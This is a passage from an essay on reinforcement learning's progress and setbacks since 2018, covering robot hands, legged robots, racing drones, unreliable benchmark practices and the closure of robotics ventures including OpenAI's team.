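The simulated world therefore became more varied only as fast as the policy could cope. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), and the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, while the arms in the QT-Opt experiments had practised for about 800 hours.

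The researchers had the hand apply the same random competition-style scramble to a solved cube in each of ten trials. Scrambling the cube this way is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence had 43 goals (26 quarter-turns and 17 flips), and reaching 22 counted as half. A trial ended after 50 goals, a drop, or about two minutes without reaching the next goal.

| Randomization and training time | Source of the face angles | Average goals reached | Half scramble | Full scramble |
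|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI announced that the robot solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles. The 60% figure is for scrambles that need 15 quarter-turns. Both figures depended on a modified cube with Bluetooth sensors that reported the angle of each face. The 20% figure comes from two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Individual steps were much more reliable than full solves. If each of the 43 steps had the same independent chance of success, a 20% chance of completing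 them all would imply about 96% for each one.

The experiments gave good evidence for automatic randomization. On the simpler block task, a policy trained for two weeks with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row on the real hand, while one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The policy also seemed to adapt to the cube it was handling. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4, and it temporarily lost part of this speed gain when the researchers erased its memory. The physical hand could still turn faces while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, though nobody measured how often it succeeded.

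Some critics objected to the word "solve". According to Design News, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the announcement misleading, chiefly because a ready-made algorithm chose the moves. The public may well have misunderstood, but this matters little for robotics because carrying out the moves was always the difficult part. Irpan agreed and was more disappointed by the sensors and the amount of manual tuning that went into the simulator. Adding tendons and pulleys to the simulated hand, so that its fingers bent like the real ones, had raised performance from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. In Irpan's view, randomization achieved little more than it had the year before, and most of the progress came from learning how to simulate a Rubik's Cube.

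OpenAI's figures partly support this. When the team reran its 2018 block policy on the updated hand, the policy averaged 4.0 successes in a row, down from 18.8, presumably because the hardware had changed. But the best policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 32 on the same hand, even though nobody had tuned the simulator for the block. So randomization had made the policy less sensitive to changes in one hand, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would help with a new task.

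In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI argued that the cube was already one of the most complicated rigid objects and that others would not be much harder. Dmitry Berenson, who studies robotic manipulation at the University of Michigan, disagreed, saying that each new task had taken a huge amount of engineering and that real cleaning jobs involve more kinds of mops, spills and floors than anyone can simulate. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT objected to learning each skill largely from scratch, since an adult who learns to whip something with a spoon does not have to relearn how to move an arm. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had told MIT Technology Review (2018) that the block-turning version would not fit into industrial work any time soon. OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by July 2021, so it never fully tested Andrychowicz's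 prediction.

### Robots that walk

Legged robots made much steadier progress over the same years. With the learned motor model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. It also got up from all nine positions Hwangbo and colleagues put it in, including one almost upside down. No training session took more than eleven hours on an ordinary personal computer, and the policies kept working for over three months while the team changed parts of the robot. However, the team had trained and tested the policies only on flat ground.

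The 2020 student policy let ANYmal walk outdoors through mud, snow, rubble and running water, although it had trained in a simulator with only rigid ground. The robot had no camera and averaged only 0.34 metres per second in mud, but the best earlier controller managed 0.20 there and often fell in the forest. In an underground search contest run by DARPA, two robots completed four 60-minute missions without the controller failing. Lee and colleagues saw this as evidence that a simulator need not reproduce the full variety of the physical world. The likely reason is that mud, snow and loose boards all make the foot sink, slip or catch. A policy that has learned to recover from slips and trips on hard ground can use the same reactions elsewhere.

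Training then became much faster. Earlier simulators ran on ordinary processors, which can handle relatively few robots at once, and they had to keep sending data to a graphics chip for the network to learn from. Nvidia's Isaac Gym ran both the physics and the learning on the graphics chip. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to simulate 4,096 ANYmals at once. The robots started on easy ground, and each one moved to harder ground once it had crossed its patch. They learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and to cross rough terrain and climb stairs with 20-centimetre steps in under 20 minutes. Earlier policies for difficult terrain had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train.

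The settings in the paper imply that each virtual robot practised for only about 12 minutes and that together they accumulated some 34 days of walking, compared with 13,000 years for the Rubik's Cube hand. The algorithm was on-policy, a kind that Google had ruled out for its robot arms because it needs so much fresh data, but a fast simulator could generate that data in almost no time. Short runs also let researchers change a reward and see the effect within the hour, which made the repeated runs that Irpan had complained about in 2018 much less of a burden. On the physical robot, the policy climbed stairs, but Rudin and colleagues capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second because the robot's map of the terrain was unreliable at higher speeds.

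The four-legged robot in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) could climb onto a 0.9-metre-high platform using learned skills. *Pretraining quadrupeds*, an Interconnects essay on the history of this work, described four-legged walking as the first practical field that RL was taking over, and predicted that the problem would come to look solved during 2023 and 2024.

Companies that sell robots also adopted RL, but more cautiously. Boston Dynamics, which mostly used classical control when Irpan wrote in 2018, later added RL to the walking software of Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. Spot's controller had worked by predicting the results of dozens of possible step patterns in under a millisecond and choosing the best. Spot already averaged hundreds of hours between falls, but this method used a lot of computing power, and changing the selection rule to fix one kind of fall could cause others. A learned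 policy took over the part of the job that was hardest to program, while the model-based controller continued to handle the rest. The company trained the policy on more than a million simulations, then tested it on its own robots, which together run for over 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell, engineers recreated the fall in simulation where they could and used it for further training or testing. Boston Dynamics reports fewer falls, especially on slippery ground, but doesn't give a rate. The case is useful evidence mainly because the company still found RL worth adding when it already had a good conventional controller and risked losing customers.

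### Racing drones

Drone racing tested the same approach at much higher speeds. In the 2019 AlphaPilot competition, the two best autonomous drones took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the course. Four years later, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions (5 of 9, 4 of 7 and 6 of 9). Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's.

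The team first trained Swift's policy in simulation, then flew the drone around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They measured how the drone's motion differed from the simulator's predictions and how far off its own position estimates were, added both kinds of error to the simulator, and trained the policy further. Swift had the advantage of reacting in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second. In eight of its ten defeats, Swift hit a gate or the other drone, and in the other two it was slower than its opponent. It also relied on the track looking the way it had during training, and it could not recover from a crash as human pilots can.

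Later drones raced without motion capture, and the one in *On Your Own* (2025) was competitive with a champion pilot. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-camera drone that won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three human world champions. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the human finalist took 20.74 seconds to win a semi-final. None of its three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, but the drone didn't record one in the final either, so the tournament is better evidence of its speed than of its reliability. The team's most reliable policy succeeded in 88% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds. The fastest took about 16 seconds and had trained with narrower ranges for several simulator settings. This is consistent with wide randomization making policies cautious, although the two policies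 also had different rewards.

These drones and the walking robots are the strongest evidence against a general halt in robot learning after 2018. The results came from physical machines and improved nearly every year, and outside organizers set the conditions for some of the tests. But each policy did only one thing, and most tasks people want robots to do require more than walking or flying.

### Why legs came before hands

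Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects. ANYmal's stiff limbs and good bearings behave much as the equations predict, and measuring its motors, the main unknown, took only four minutes. Most of its contact is through its four feet. When a robot hand turns a Rubik's Cube, several soft fingertips press and slide on a puzzle whose 26 outer pieces also press on each other. OpenAI's simulated cube could move in 66 independent ways, not counting the hand's movements.

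Small errors also matter less in walking than in handling objects. A foot that lands two centimetres from its target usually still supports the robot, and the next step can correct the error. A finger that far off may miss the cube altogether, and the attempt ends if the cube is dropped.

Hands also depend more on vision than legs do. ANYmal crossed rubble without a camera because its joint angles and body movements contain most of the information it needs, but a hand also needs the position of the object. When cameras replaced the sensors in the Rubik's Cube, success on the half scramble dropped from 60% to 20%. Irpan had argued that vision transfers well from simulation and that forces are the main difficulty in manipulation. OpenAI's result largely fits this view, since the vision network judged the cube's orientation almost as well in real images as in rendered ones. However, its error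 for the top face was still about 16 degrees, compared with about 6 for the sensors, and that difference seems to have been enough to lower the success rate on such a delicate task.

The biggest difference between walking and handling objects is probably the variety of tasks. A walking robot has essentially one job, to move at the requested speed without falling, and a reward can score that at every instant. The same policy is useful wherever the robot goes. Handling objects involves many different jobs, and each may need its own simulated objects and its own reward. For example, months spent modelling a Rubik's Cube do little to help train a robot to use a mop. Interconnects also mentions practical advantages. Four-legged robots are stable enough for safe experiments, and the Zurich laboratory behind much of the work was closely involved in developing the ANYmal robot, so it could probably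 change the hardware when that made learning easier.

### Practice on the real robot after simulation

In 2019, Irpan saw two possible outcomes. Either better simulators and enormous computing power would eventually be enough to train robots, or simulation would only ever prepare them for practice in the real world. Training in simulation alone has made a lot of progress on walking, but the second outcome looks more likely for manipulation, and researchers have been working out how to make real-world practice reliable.

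A policy may lose the skill it learned in simulation if training simply continues on the physical robot, as *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) shows. This happens because the critic, the network that estimates the value of each action, learned from simulated physics and so overestimates some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts towards those actions, which take the robot into situations where the critic's estimates are even worse.

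Their remedy is to keep old data in the training mix and to change the policy less often than the critic. In a simplified analysis, the distortion in each policy update is at most proportional to

β · qᴹ · e

Here e is the critic's error, β is the size of the policy update, M is the number of critic updates before each policy update, and q is the share of the error that remains after one critic update. If q is 0.9, 20 critic updates leave only 12% of the error. The critic's estimates therefore become more accurate for the real robot before they are used to update the policy.

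The team did more than 100 training runs on a four-legged robot, a remote-controlled racing car and an arm that lifts a cube using camera images. The full method improved all three steadily, while several common default settings made learning unstable. The method makes a known approach more dependable, but lifting one cube is much simpler than most household tasks, and people had to reset the robots by hand after every episode. Many other groups have turned to human demonstrations as the starting point for manipulation.

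### Locomotion in 2026

Nikita Rudin, who led the 2021 work on fast training and now runs the company Flexion Robotics, thinks even locomotion is "still far from 'solved'", according to the notes to The TWIML AI Podcast's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026). Part of the reason Rudin gives is that visual input adds noise and makes the move from simulation to reality much harder. One response, which Rudin calls "real-to-sim", is to correct the simulator with data from physical robots, much as Swift's designers did for a single race track. Rudin has a commercial interest in the remaining problems, but few people have contributed more to progress in robot walking.

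Some problems with walking remain in humanoid robots. Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin said in a webinar that a standard training recipe now works on any four-legged robot, but that humanoids trained the same way tend to take small, unsteady steps. Falling usually brings the largest penalty in training, so they learn to stay upright above all else. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves much more smoothly because its training also uses recordings of human movement. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that two-legged robots still cannot walk safely close to people.

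## 2018 to 2023: benchmarks that rewarded the wrong progress

Most RL research in these years involved no physical machine. Researchers developed algorithms in simulators and compared them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. One was the collection of Atari games that DQN had made famous. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues had proposed it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a test of general AI, since the games were all different and were designed to challenge people. Large comparisons typically used 57 of them. Another was a group of simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a swimmer, which earn reward mainly by moving forward.

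To combine results from different Atari games, researchers rescaled each score:

normalized score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A program that plays no better than chance gets 0, and one that matches an average human gets 1. Papers then reported the mean or median score over all the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that both can mislead. Two well-known programs scored above 50 on the game James Bond. Over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as matching humans on all the others. A program can also score 0 on almost half the games without lowering the median. According to *Leveling the Playing Field*, scores were also hard to compare because papers applied different rules of play, such as how often a program could press a button.

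These numbers were expensive to produce. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimated that training on one game took about five days on a $6,000 graphics processor. Five runs on each of 57 games took 1,425 days of processor time, before any tuning. Their paper, *Revisiting Rainbow*, repeated the study behind Rainbow on much smaller tasks, some of which took under two hours on an ordinary processor. Combining all of Rainbow's improvements again worked best overall, but one of them could make DQN worse when added alone. A small laboratory could have afforded to learn most of this but would have struggled to publish it. In Obando-Ceron and Castro's experience, it was quite difficult to get a new method into a major conference without results on Atari or simulated bodies.

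### What the graphs left out

A typical paper plotted the score against the number of frames or simulator steps, known as samples. This measured the weakness that Irpan had complained about, and it didn't depend on the speed of the computer. But the graph didn't show how much computation went into each sample. A method could score better with the same number of samples by updating its network more often on stored data, using a larger network or planning further ahead, even if every experiment then took much longer.

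Suppose training needs N steps, each step of the simulator or robot takes s seconds, and the software makes u network updates per step at c seconds each. The total time is

T = N(s + u·c)

Suppose method A needs a million steps with one update per step, and method B needs half a million steps with eight updates per step. On the usual graph, which counts only steps, B is twice as good. If a simulator step takes 1 millisecond and an update takes 5, A finishes in 1 hour 40 minutes and B in 5 hours 42 minutes. On a robot that takes half a second per step, A needs 5.8 days and B only 3.1. B is therefore the better method for a robot, but nearly all researchers worked in simulators, where A is faster.

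Slow software made the experiments longer still. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) estimates that standard tools trained at hundreds to thousands of steps per second and left modern graphics processors 80 to 95% idle. RL is so sensitive to its settings that an accurate comparison of two methods often takes hundreds or thousands of experiments, which few university groups could run at this speed.

However, using fewer samples did not have to make training slower. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) came close to Rainbow's median score with a twentieth of the data and 7.5 hours of training on one graphics processor. The usual graphs gave researchers little reason to look for such improvements.

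### Better by luck

Because experiments were this slow, researchers ran few of them, and luck had a large effect on the results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran an algorithm called TRPO ten times on the half-cheetah, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that the algorithms were different. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split doesn't show how often this happens. But researchers normally used five runs or fewer, which was evidently few enough for chance alone to make one of two identical methods look better.

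The choice of code mattered as much as the seed. Henderson and colleagues tested three published versions of TRPO on the half-cheetah with the same network size, again with five runs each. The original code averaged 1,939 points, another group's version 834, and a later one from OpenAI 205. It would have been much easier to report an improvement over the OpenAI version than over the other two. The ranking of algorithms also changed from one body to the next. DDPG scored about four times as much as TRPO on the half-cheetah but only a little over half as much on the hopper. On the swimmer, a policy could earn a respectable score of about 130 points by curling up and flailing instead of swimming.

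Some researchers reported only their best few runs. Suppose two groups test the same method under different names, each with five runs, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The first group publishes its average and the second its best run:

expected average of five runs = μ

expected best of five runs ≈ μ + 1.16σ

The second method looks about 1.2 standard deviations better, although the two are identical. The original TRPO code's five runs had a standard deviation of about 313 points, so the best of five would typically reach about 2,300 instead of the mean of 1,939, an apparent improvement of 19%. The bias grows with the number of runs, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

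Agarwal and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Atari 100k, a set of 26 games on which a program gets only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. A method called CURL appeared to beat an earlier one called DER, but CURL's published score came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

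To measure the effect of luck more generally, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games, for 13,000 runs in total. They then repeatedly drew small random sets of runs and calculated each set's median score, as if each set were a separate paper. Most published results on this benchmark used three or five runs, but a reliable median required 50 to 100. Even with 25 runs, comparing medians could only detect improvements of about 25% or more.

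Published results on simulated bodies were no more reliable. When Agarwal and colleagues took the uncertainty into account, most of the algorithms they checked did not consistently rank above the ones those algorithms were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, several claimed improvements had only a 50 to 70% chance of beating the older method on a given game.

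This casts more doubt on small gains than on large ones. No choice of seeds could explain Rainbow's lead over the 2015 version of DQN, for example. But if most papers report small gains and many of these are noise, researchers can't tell which ideas to build on.

### Mannor and Tamar's complaints

By January 2023 some senior researchers thought such habits were holding back the whole field. In *Towards Deployable RL*, Mannor and Tamar (2023) blamed the field's stagnation on five research practices that they thought had made sense in 2015. Both work at the Technion in Israel, and Mannor also works at Nvidia.

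The first was overfitting to benchmarks, or tuning methods until they suit one set of tasks and little else. The best methods for Atari had become very different from the best ones for MuJoCo, which is a bad sign if either is supposed to measure general ability. Solving a benchmark also left nothing that other people could use, whereas a vision network trained on ImageNet is useful in many products. A reply called *On RL Stagnation* objects that language researchers also chase tiny reductions in benchmark error rates, which turn out to be valuable. That is true, but it rather supports Mannor and Tamar. Better scores on a language benchmark tend to carry over to real uses because the benchmark consists of language, while few people need a better Atari player.

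They also thought the focus on sample counts was wrong. In their experience, computing is often cheap compared with engineers' time, and recorded demonstrations can greatly speed up learning. A company also needs a system it can test, debug and connect to other software. Much of the work is deciding what the program should observe, which actions it can take and what to reward, and the standard benchmarks fix all of this in advance.

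They complained that theory had drifted away from practice. Theorists mostly studied problems with a small, finite number of situations and actions, which no real system has. Their guarantees were too pessimistic and ignored the prior knowledge that engineers build into an algorithm.

Competition was also uneven, since scores depended on network size, tuning skill and experiment budget as well as on the idea being tested. They thought leading conferences had come to prefer huge experiments to new concepts. They also criticized a lack of rigour. One spectacular demonstration could persuade people that a problem was solved and discourage further work on it, while papers almost never reported failures. They gave Procgen's simple two-dimensional maze as an example of a problem that remained unsolved.

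Mannor and Tamar deliberately named no offenders, so their essay is testimony from experienced people, not a study. The experiments on seeds, code and budgets support their last two complaints well, but the others are harder to check. They proposed replacing benchmarks with "challenges", problems whose solution would be valuable whatever the method, and sorting entries into weight classes by the computing power used.

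*On RL Stagnation* accepts that all five practices contributed but doubts that they explain a slowdown. Uneven budgets and weak experiments are just as common in other fields, some of which were flourishing. Researchers were also already working this way when RL seemed to be succeeding, since Henderson and colleagues published their results in 2017, at the height of the boom. Bad habits probably did more harm later, when the easy large gains were gone and progress depended on recognizing small ones.

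### Suarez's account of the decline

Joseph Suarez puts more weight on slow experiments. In a 2025 essay, *The Tragedy of Reinforcement Learning*, he dates the decline to 2019 to 2022, when the number of papers grew but fewer were lasting breakthroughs, simulators were slow, many results could not be reproduced, and talented people left for language models. These causes reinforce each other. If one experiment takes days, a student can't run enough of them to find out whether an idea works, so the literature fills with unreliable claims. Fields where results come quickly then become more attractive to researchers.

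Suarez also has a commercial interest in fast RL. Suarez's free software for it, PufferLib, comes from PufferAI, a company that builds fast simulators for paying clients. *PufferLib 3.0*, the company's 2025 release announcement, advertises service contracts from $10,000 a month. In academic research, according to a PufferAI beginner's guide, a new algorithm may do 20% better than an old one when the settings alone can change the result threefold. "So why even bother developing fancy new algorithms if you can't test them properly?" PufferAI asks in the guide, and answers that this is how people get published. It adds that many of those who built faster simulators left academia because it treated them badly.

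The diagnosis fits research on new algorithms better than it fits RL as a whole. The same four years produced MuZero, walking robots that could cross rubble and mud, and simulators in which a four-legged robot could learn to walk in minutes. *On RL Stagnation* adds AlphaTensor, a 2022 program that used RL to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. The paper argues that people hold RL to a higher standard because they expect it to discover things no human knew, yet are impressed when a chatbot writes as well as an average person. But many of these successes came from large companies or a few specialized laboratories, so they don't rule out hard times for everyone else.

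PufferLib's speed is the best evidence that much of the waiting was unnecessary. Suarez rewrote simple games in C and removed redundant copying of data between the simulator and the learning software. Version 2.0 trained small networks on these games at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card. Version 3.0 raised the maximum to about 4 million and solved a version of Breakout in 20 to 30 seconds. Its largest experiment covered roughly 12,000 years of play in 3 days and 8 hours on six cards. By October 2026, PufferAI's installation test for version 5.0 was a Breakout run that took under a second.

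These figures are for PufferAI's own games, which take much less computation to run than the originals. On real Atari games, version 2.0 reached at most 30,000 steps per second. That was still 30 times faster than a widely used library, so better engineering helps with the standard benchmarks too, but most of the headline speed comes from replacing them. Version 5.0 does not support Atari because, according to its documentation, outside simulators were at least 100 times slower than PufferLib itself, though Atari may return later.

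Emerge Lab, an outside group, has had a similar experience with a more practical task. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving simulator that trained at about 50,000 steps per second until a PufferAI engineer rebuilt it, raising the speed to about 200,000. The paper reports 300,000 for the next version. This is useful support, although Suarez is one of the co-authors.

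Faster simulation can make research more reliable, because a student with one graphics card can run hundreds of experiments in a day and find out whether an improvement is real. That doesn't mean it would have given robots general skills, and Suarez doesn't claim so in the PufferLib paper, which leaves simulators with heavy physics to other tools. OpenAI's robot hand had about as much simulated experience as PufferLib's largest experiment and still failed most full scrambles. Faster software also doesn't speed up practice on a physical arm.

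### Samples or computing time

The critics agree that researchers paid too much attention to sample counts but disagree about what to measure instead. Suarez and *On RL Stagnation* argue for measuring time, since faster experiments speed up everything else. Mannor and Tamar care more about engineers' time and the value of the finished system. Robot builders have a good reason to keep counting samples, as the example of methods A and B showed.

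*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) offers a way to settle much of this. Sometimes the simulator is itself the problem to be solved, as in Go or the search for a better way to multiply matrices. Researchers may run thousands of copies at once, restart from any position and keep the best policy they find, so total computation is the right measure. In other work, the simulator stands in for a machine that must learn while operating, such as a robot or a water treatment plant. There is only one plant, and every mistake during learning has real consequences, so the right measures are sample efficiency and performance during training.

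Researchers often did not make clear which of these they were attempting, and many papers mixed the two. Vandergrift and colleagues tested PQN, a fast algorithm that can learn from as many as 1,024 copies of a simulator at once. With one copy of a miniature Atari game, it was much slower than with 128, and it scored worse until they changed how often it updated its network. Someone who chose PQN for its speed would therefore be disappointed when using it on a single real machine.

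Tuning causes a similar problem. Rainbow has 25 settings, and researchers normally try many combinations but report only how well the best one learns, leaving the samples used in the other runs off the graph. A robot would have to carry out those failed runs too, so published sample counts can badly understate how much practice a new task would take. In many papers, researchers also paused training to test a frozen policy without its random exploratory actions, which makes learning look smoother and safer than it is.

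Training in simulation for later use on a robot is a third case, which Vandergrift and colleagues mostly set aside. While the policy is in the simulator, the main constraint is computing time, and this is how the four-legged robots learned to walk so quickly. Samples become scarce again once training moves to the physical robot. Faster simulators were therefore the right goal for walking, but the focus on sample efficiency made sense for robot hands that must learn by touching real objects. However, the standard benchmarks measured sample efficiency under conditions that no real robot has.

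Researchers who use RL to train language models have largely adopted computation as their measure. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes how they fit a curve to the success rate R after C hours of processor time:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling the method approaches, C_mid is the amount of computation at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. Researchers fit the curve to runs of 3,500 to 8,000 hours and use it to predict runs of up to 100,000. The fitted curve makes it easy to spot a method that learns quickly but has a low ceiling, which a graph that stops at a fixed number of samples may not show.

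Evaluation has improved slowly since 2018. Agarwal and colleagues released free software for calculating uncertainty from a handful of runs. They also proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of scores before averaging and needs far fewer runs than the median. By 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was using a checklist to ask authors whether they had reported error bars. But *Benchmarking Is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) finds that misleading claims persist, partly because rigorous comparisons often need more computation than researchers have. Castro, who co-wrote both the study of Rainbow's costs and the one on statistical uncertainty, still warns in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) that the pursuit of high scores leads to overfitting and takes priority over understanding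 how programs learn.

### Robots without a common test

Robotics had the opposite problem, with hardly any shared tests on physical machines. Anyone can download the same Atari game, but two laboratories rarely have the same arm, gripper, camera, objects and lighting. Google could show that QT-Opt beat the company's earlier grasping method, but if another laboratory had reported a similar success rate with its own objects, nobody could have told which method was better. Independent contests made comparison easier in walking and drone racing, but there were few for manipulation.

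Money and time were both obstacles. Companies could in principle set challenges for robots, but *On RL Stagnation* points out that giving every entrant a free robot is not economically viable. Testing is also slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory needs about 200 attempts with each. OpenAI tested each version of its cube-solving hand ten times. If a household task takes five minutes, including the time to put everything back, 200 attempts with each of two policies take 33 hours of supervised robot work.

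Researchers relied on simulated benchmarks because they were cheap and gave everyone the same task. These benchmarks could not measure whether a robot would work in an unfamiliar kitchen, and most shared physical tests of such abilities did not appear until 2025 and 2026.

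## 2018 to 2023: money and people leave

In January 2023, the month Mannor and Tamar published their complaints about RL research, Alphabet broke up Everyday Robots, its project to build a general-purpose robot that could learn. Other companies had been giving up on robots since 2018, often for reasons that had little to do with how well robots learn.

### Robots that did not sell

Rethink Robotics closed in October 2018, and two makers of home robots, Jibo and Anki, had also failed by the spring of 2019. Around the same time, Honda stopped developing Asimo, its walking humanoid, after more than a decade. In 2018 the Japanese investor SoftBank put $375 million into Zume, a Californian company that made pizza with robots, at a valuation of $2.25 billion. According to The Robot Report, Zume had spent its money by 2020, laid off more than half its staff and switched to compostable packaging.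 It closed in 2023.

None of these companies sold robots that learned by trial and error, so their failures are poor evidence about RL. But the failures probably made investors warier of robotics in general.

### OpenAI stops robotics research

OpenAI had relied on trial and error more than almost anyone. In October 2020, a year after presenting the Rubik's Cube hand, it decided to stop robotics research and move the team to other projects. The decision became public only in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it in the Gradient Dissent podcast interview *What could make AI conscious?* A spokesperson then confirmed the October date to VentureBeat.

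Zaremba's main reason was a shortage of data. OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever data were plentiful, and many other fields had far more data than robotics. When the team began, its members thought they could get very far with RL and self-generated data, which a robot or simulator produces as the policy practises. By 2021 Zaremba believed that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could come afterwards.

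His example of pretraining was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. It learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and in doing so formed internal representations that let it attempt many tasks straight away. People had already written the text, so OpenAI did not have to label it or run machines to produce it. Starting RL from a network like this removes much of the blind search in the ten-choice example, because the network already makes sensible attempts. Robotics had nothing equivalent, since nobody had spent decades recording the camera images and motor commands of robots doing chores.

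The factor of 100 is a figure of speech, and Zaremba offered no measurement to support it, but the rough comparison is easy to defend. An enormous amount of simulated practice had produced a single, unreliable skill on one robot hand. GPT-3 was also expensive to train, but by the time the news came out, developers were using it in more than 300 applications.

Besides the lack of data, computation was a problem. Zaremba thought that powerful video models might eventually make manipulation much easier to learn, but video needs orders of magnitude more computation than text. A number that identifies one of 50,000 words fits into two bytes, while an uncompressed colour image of 200 by 200 pixels takes 120,000 bytes. Raw size exaggerates the difference, though, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical. A good video model would also be very large, and a robot has to run its model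 in real time. Zaremba preferred fields with one or two such problems to a field with several at once.

He still believed quite strongly in the approach, and said OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company. But its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn any task a person can, and he no longer thought robots were the best route. He also complained that people had been making humanoids walk in simulation for years and that none of it worked in reality. That may have been fair for humanoids, but he was too gloomy about training in simulation more generally, because the four-legged ANYmal had already crossed mud and snow with a policy trained that way.

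When asked how he would run a robotics company, Zaremba described a very different method from his team's. He would find a big enough market that required only fairly simple movements, hire plenty of people to operate the robots, record a million trajectories (each covering everything the robot observes and does during one attempt) and train a model on them. He thought people were so excited about RL that they shied away from ordinary supervised learning. A well-funded company could have carried out this plan. At 30 seconds per attempt, a million attempts would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for 50 operators.

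OpenAI gave a slightly different reason in its own statement. It had made faster progress in its RL research with other approaches, such as RL with human feedback, where the reward comes from people's judgements of a model's answers. So OpenAI kept working on RL after it gave up robots. VentureBeat also suspected commercial motives, since robotics needs a lot of capital, while Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and was building GPT-3 into its products. Zaremba did not mention money, but his explanation is compatible with VentureBeat's, because abundant text made language models both better and easier to sell.

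### Layoffs in 2022 and closures in 2023

*Robotics Company Setbacks Belie Industry Strength, Say Experts* (Demaitre, 2022) lists six companies that announced cuts or closures within a few weeks in the summer of 2022. Starship, which makes delivery robots, cut 11% of its staff to meet profit targets, months after raising $100 million. Nuro, another delivery company, had raised $600 million the previous November; it laid off only ten people but closed its Phoenix office. DoorDash shut down Chowbotics, a maker of salad robots that it had bought the year before. Fabric, which built small automated warehouses, laid off 40% of its 300 employees because most of its customers wanted to run the equipment themselves. Pudu, a Chinese maker of restaurant robots, blamed its cuts on the pandemic, falling private investment and the long time it would take to become profitable. The self-driving company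 Argo AI cut 150 jobs.

Yet North American robot sales in the first quarter of 2022 were 43% higher by value than a year earlier. Jeff Burnstein, president of the trade association that published this figure, said mobile robots were spreading quickly in warehouses, while service robots were at a very early stage. Aaron Prather of FedEx thought some companies had promised too much and some investors had not done enough research. The investor Oliver Mitchell questioned whether making salad or pizza was the most economical use of a robot. All three had reasons to defend the industry, but the sales figures support their claim that demand for established robots was strong.

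The closures of 2023 also had commercial causes. Karakuri, which made meal-assembly robots, ran out of money after talks with a kitchen-equipment manufacturer collapsed. XACT Robotics, a surgical company with 65 employees, had too little revenue and lost a potential buyer. Vorwerk, a German manufacturer, closed its robot-vacuum subsidiary Neato in a restructuring. The drone maker Skydio stopped selling to consumers a few months after raising $230 million, but continued to supply companies and government agencies.

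### Everyday Robots

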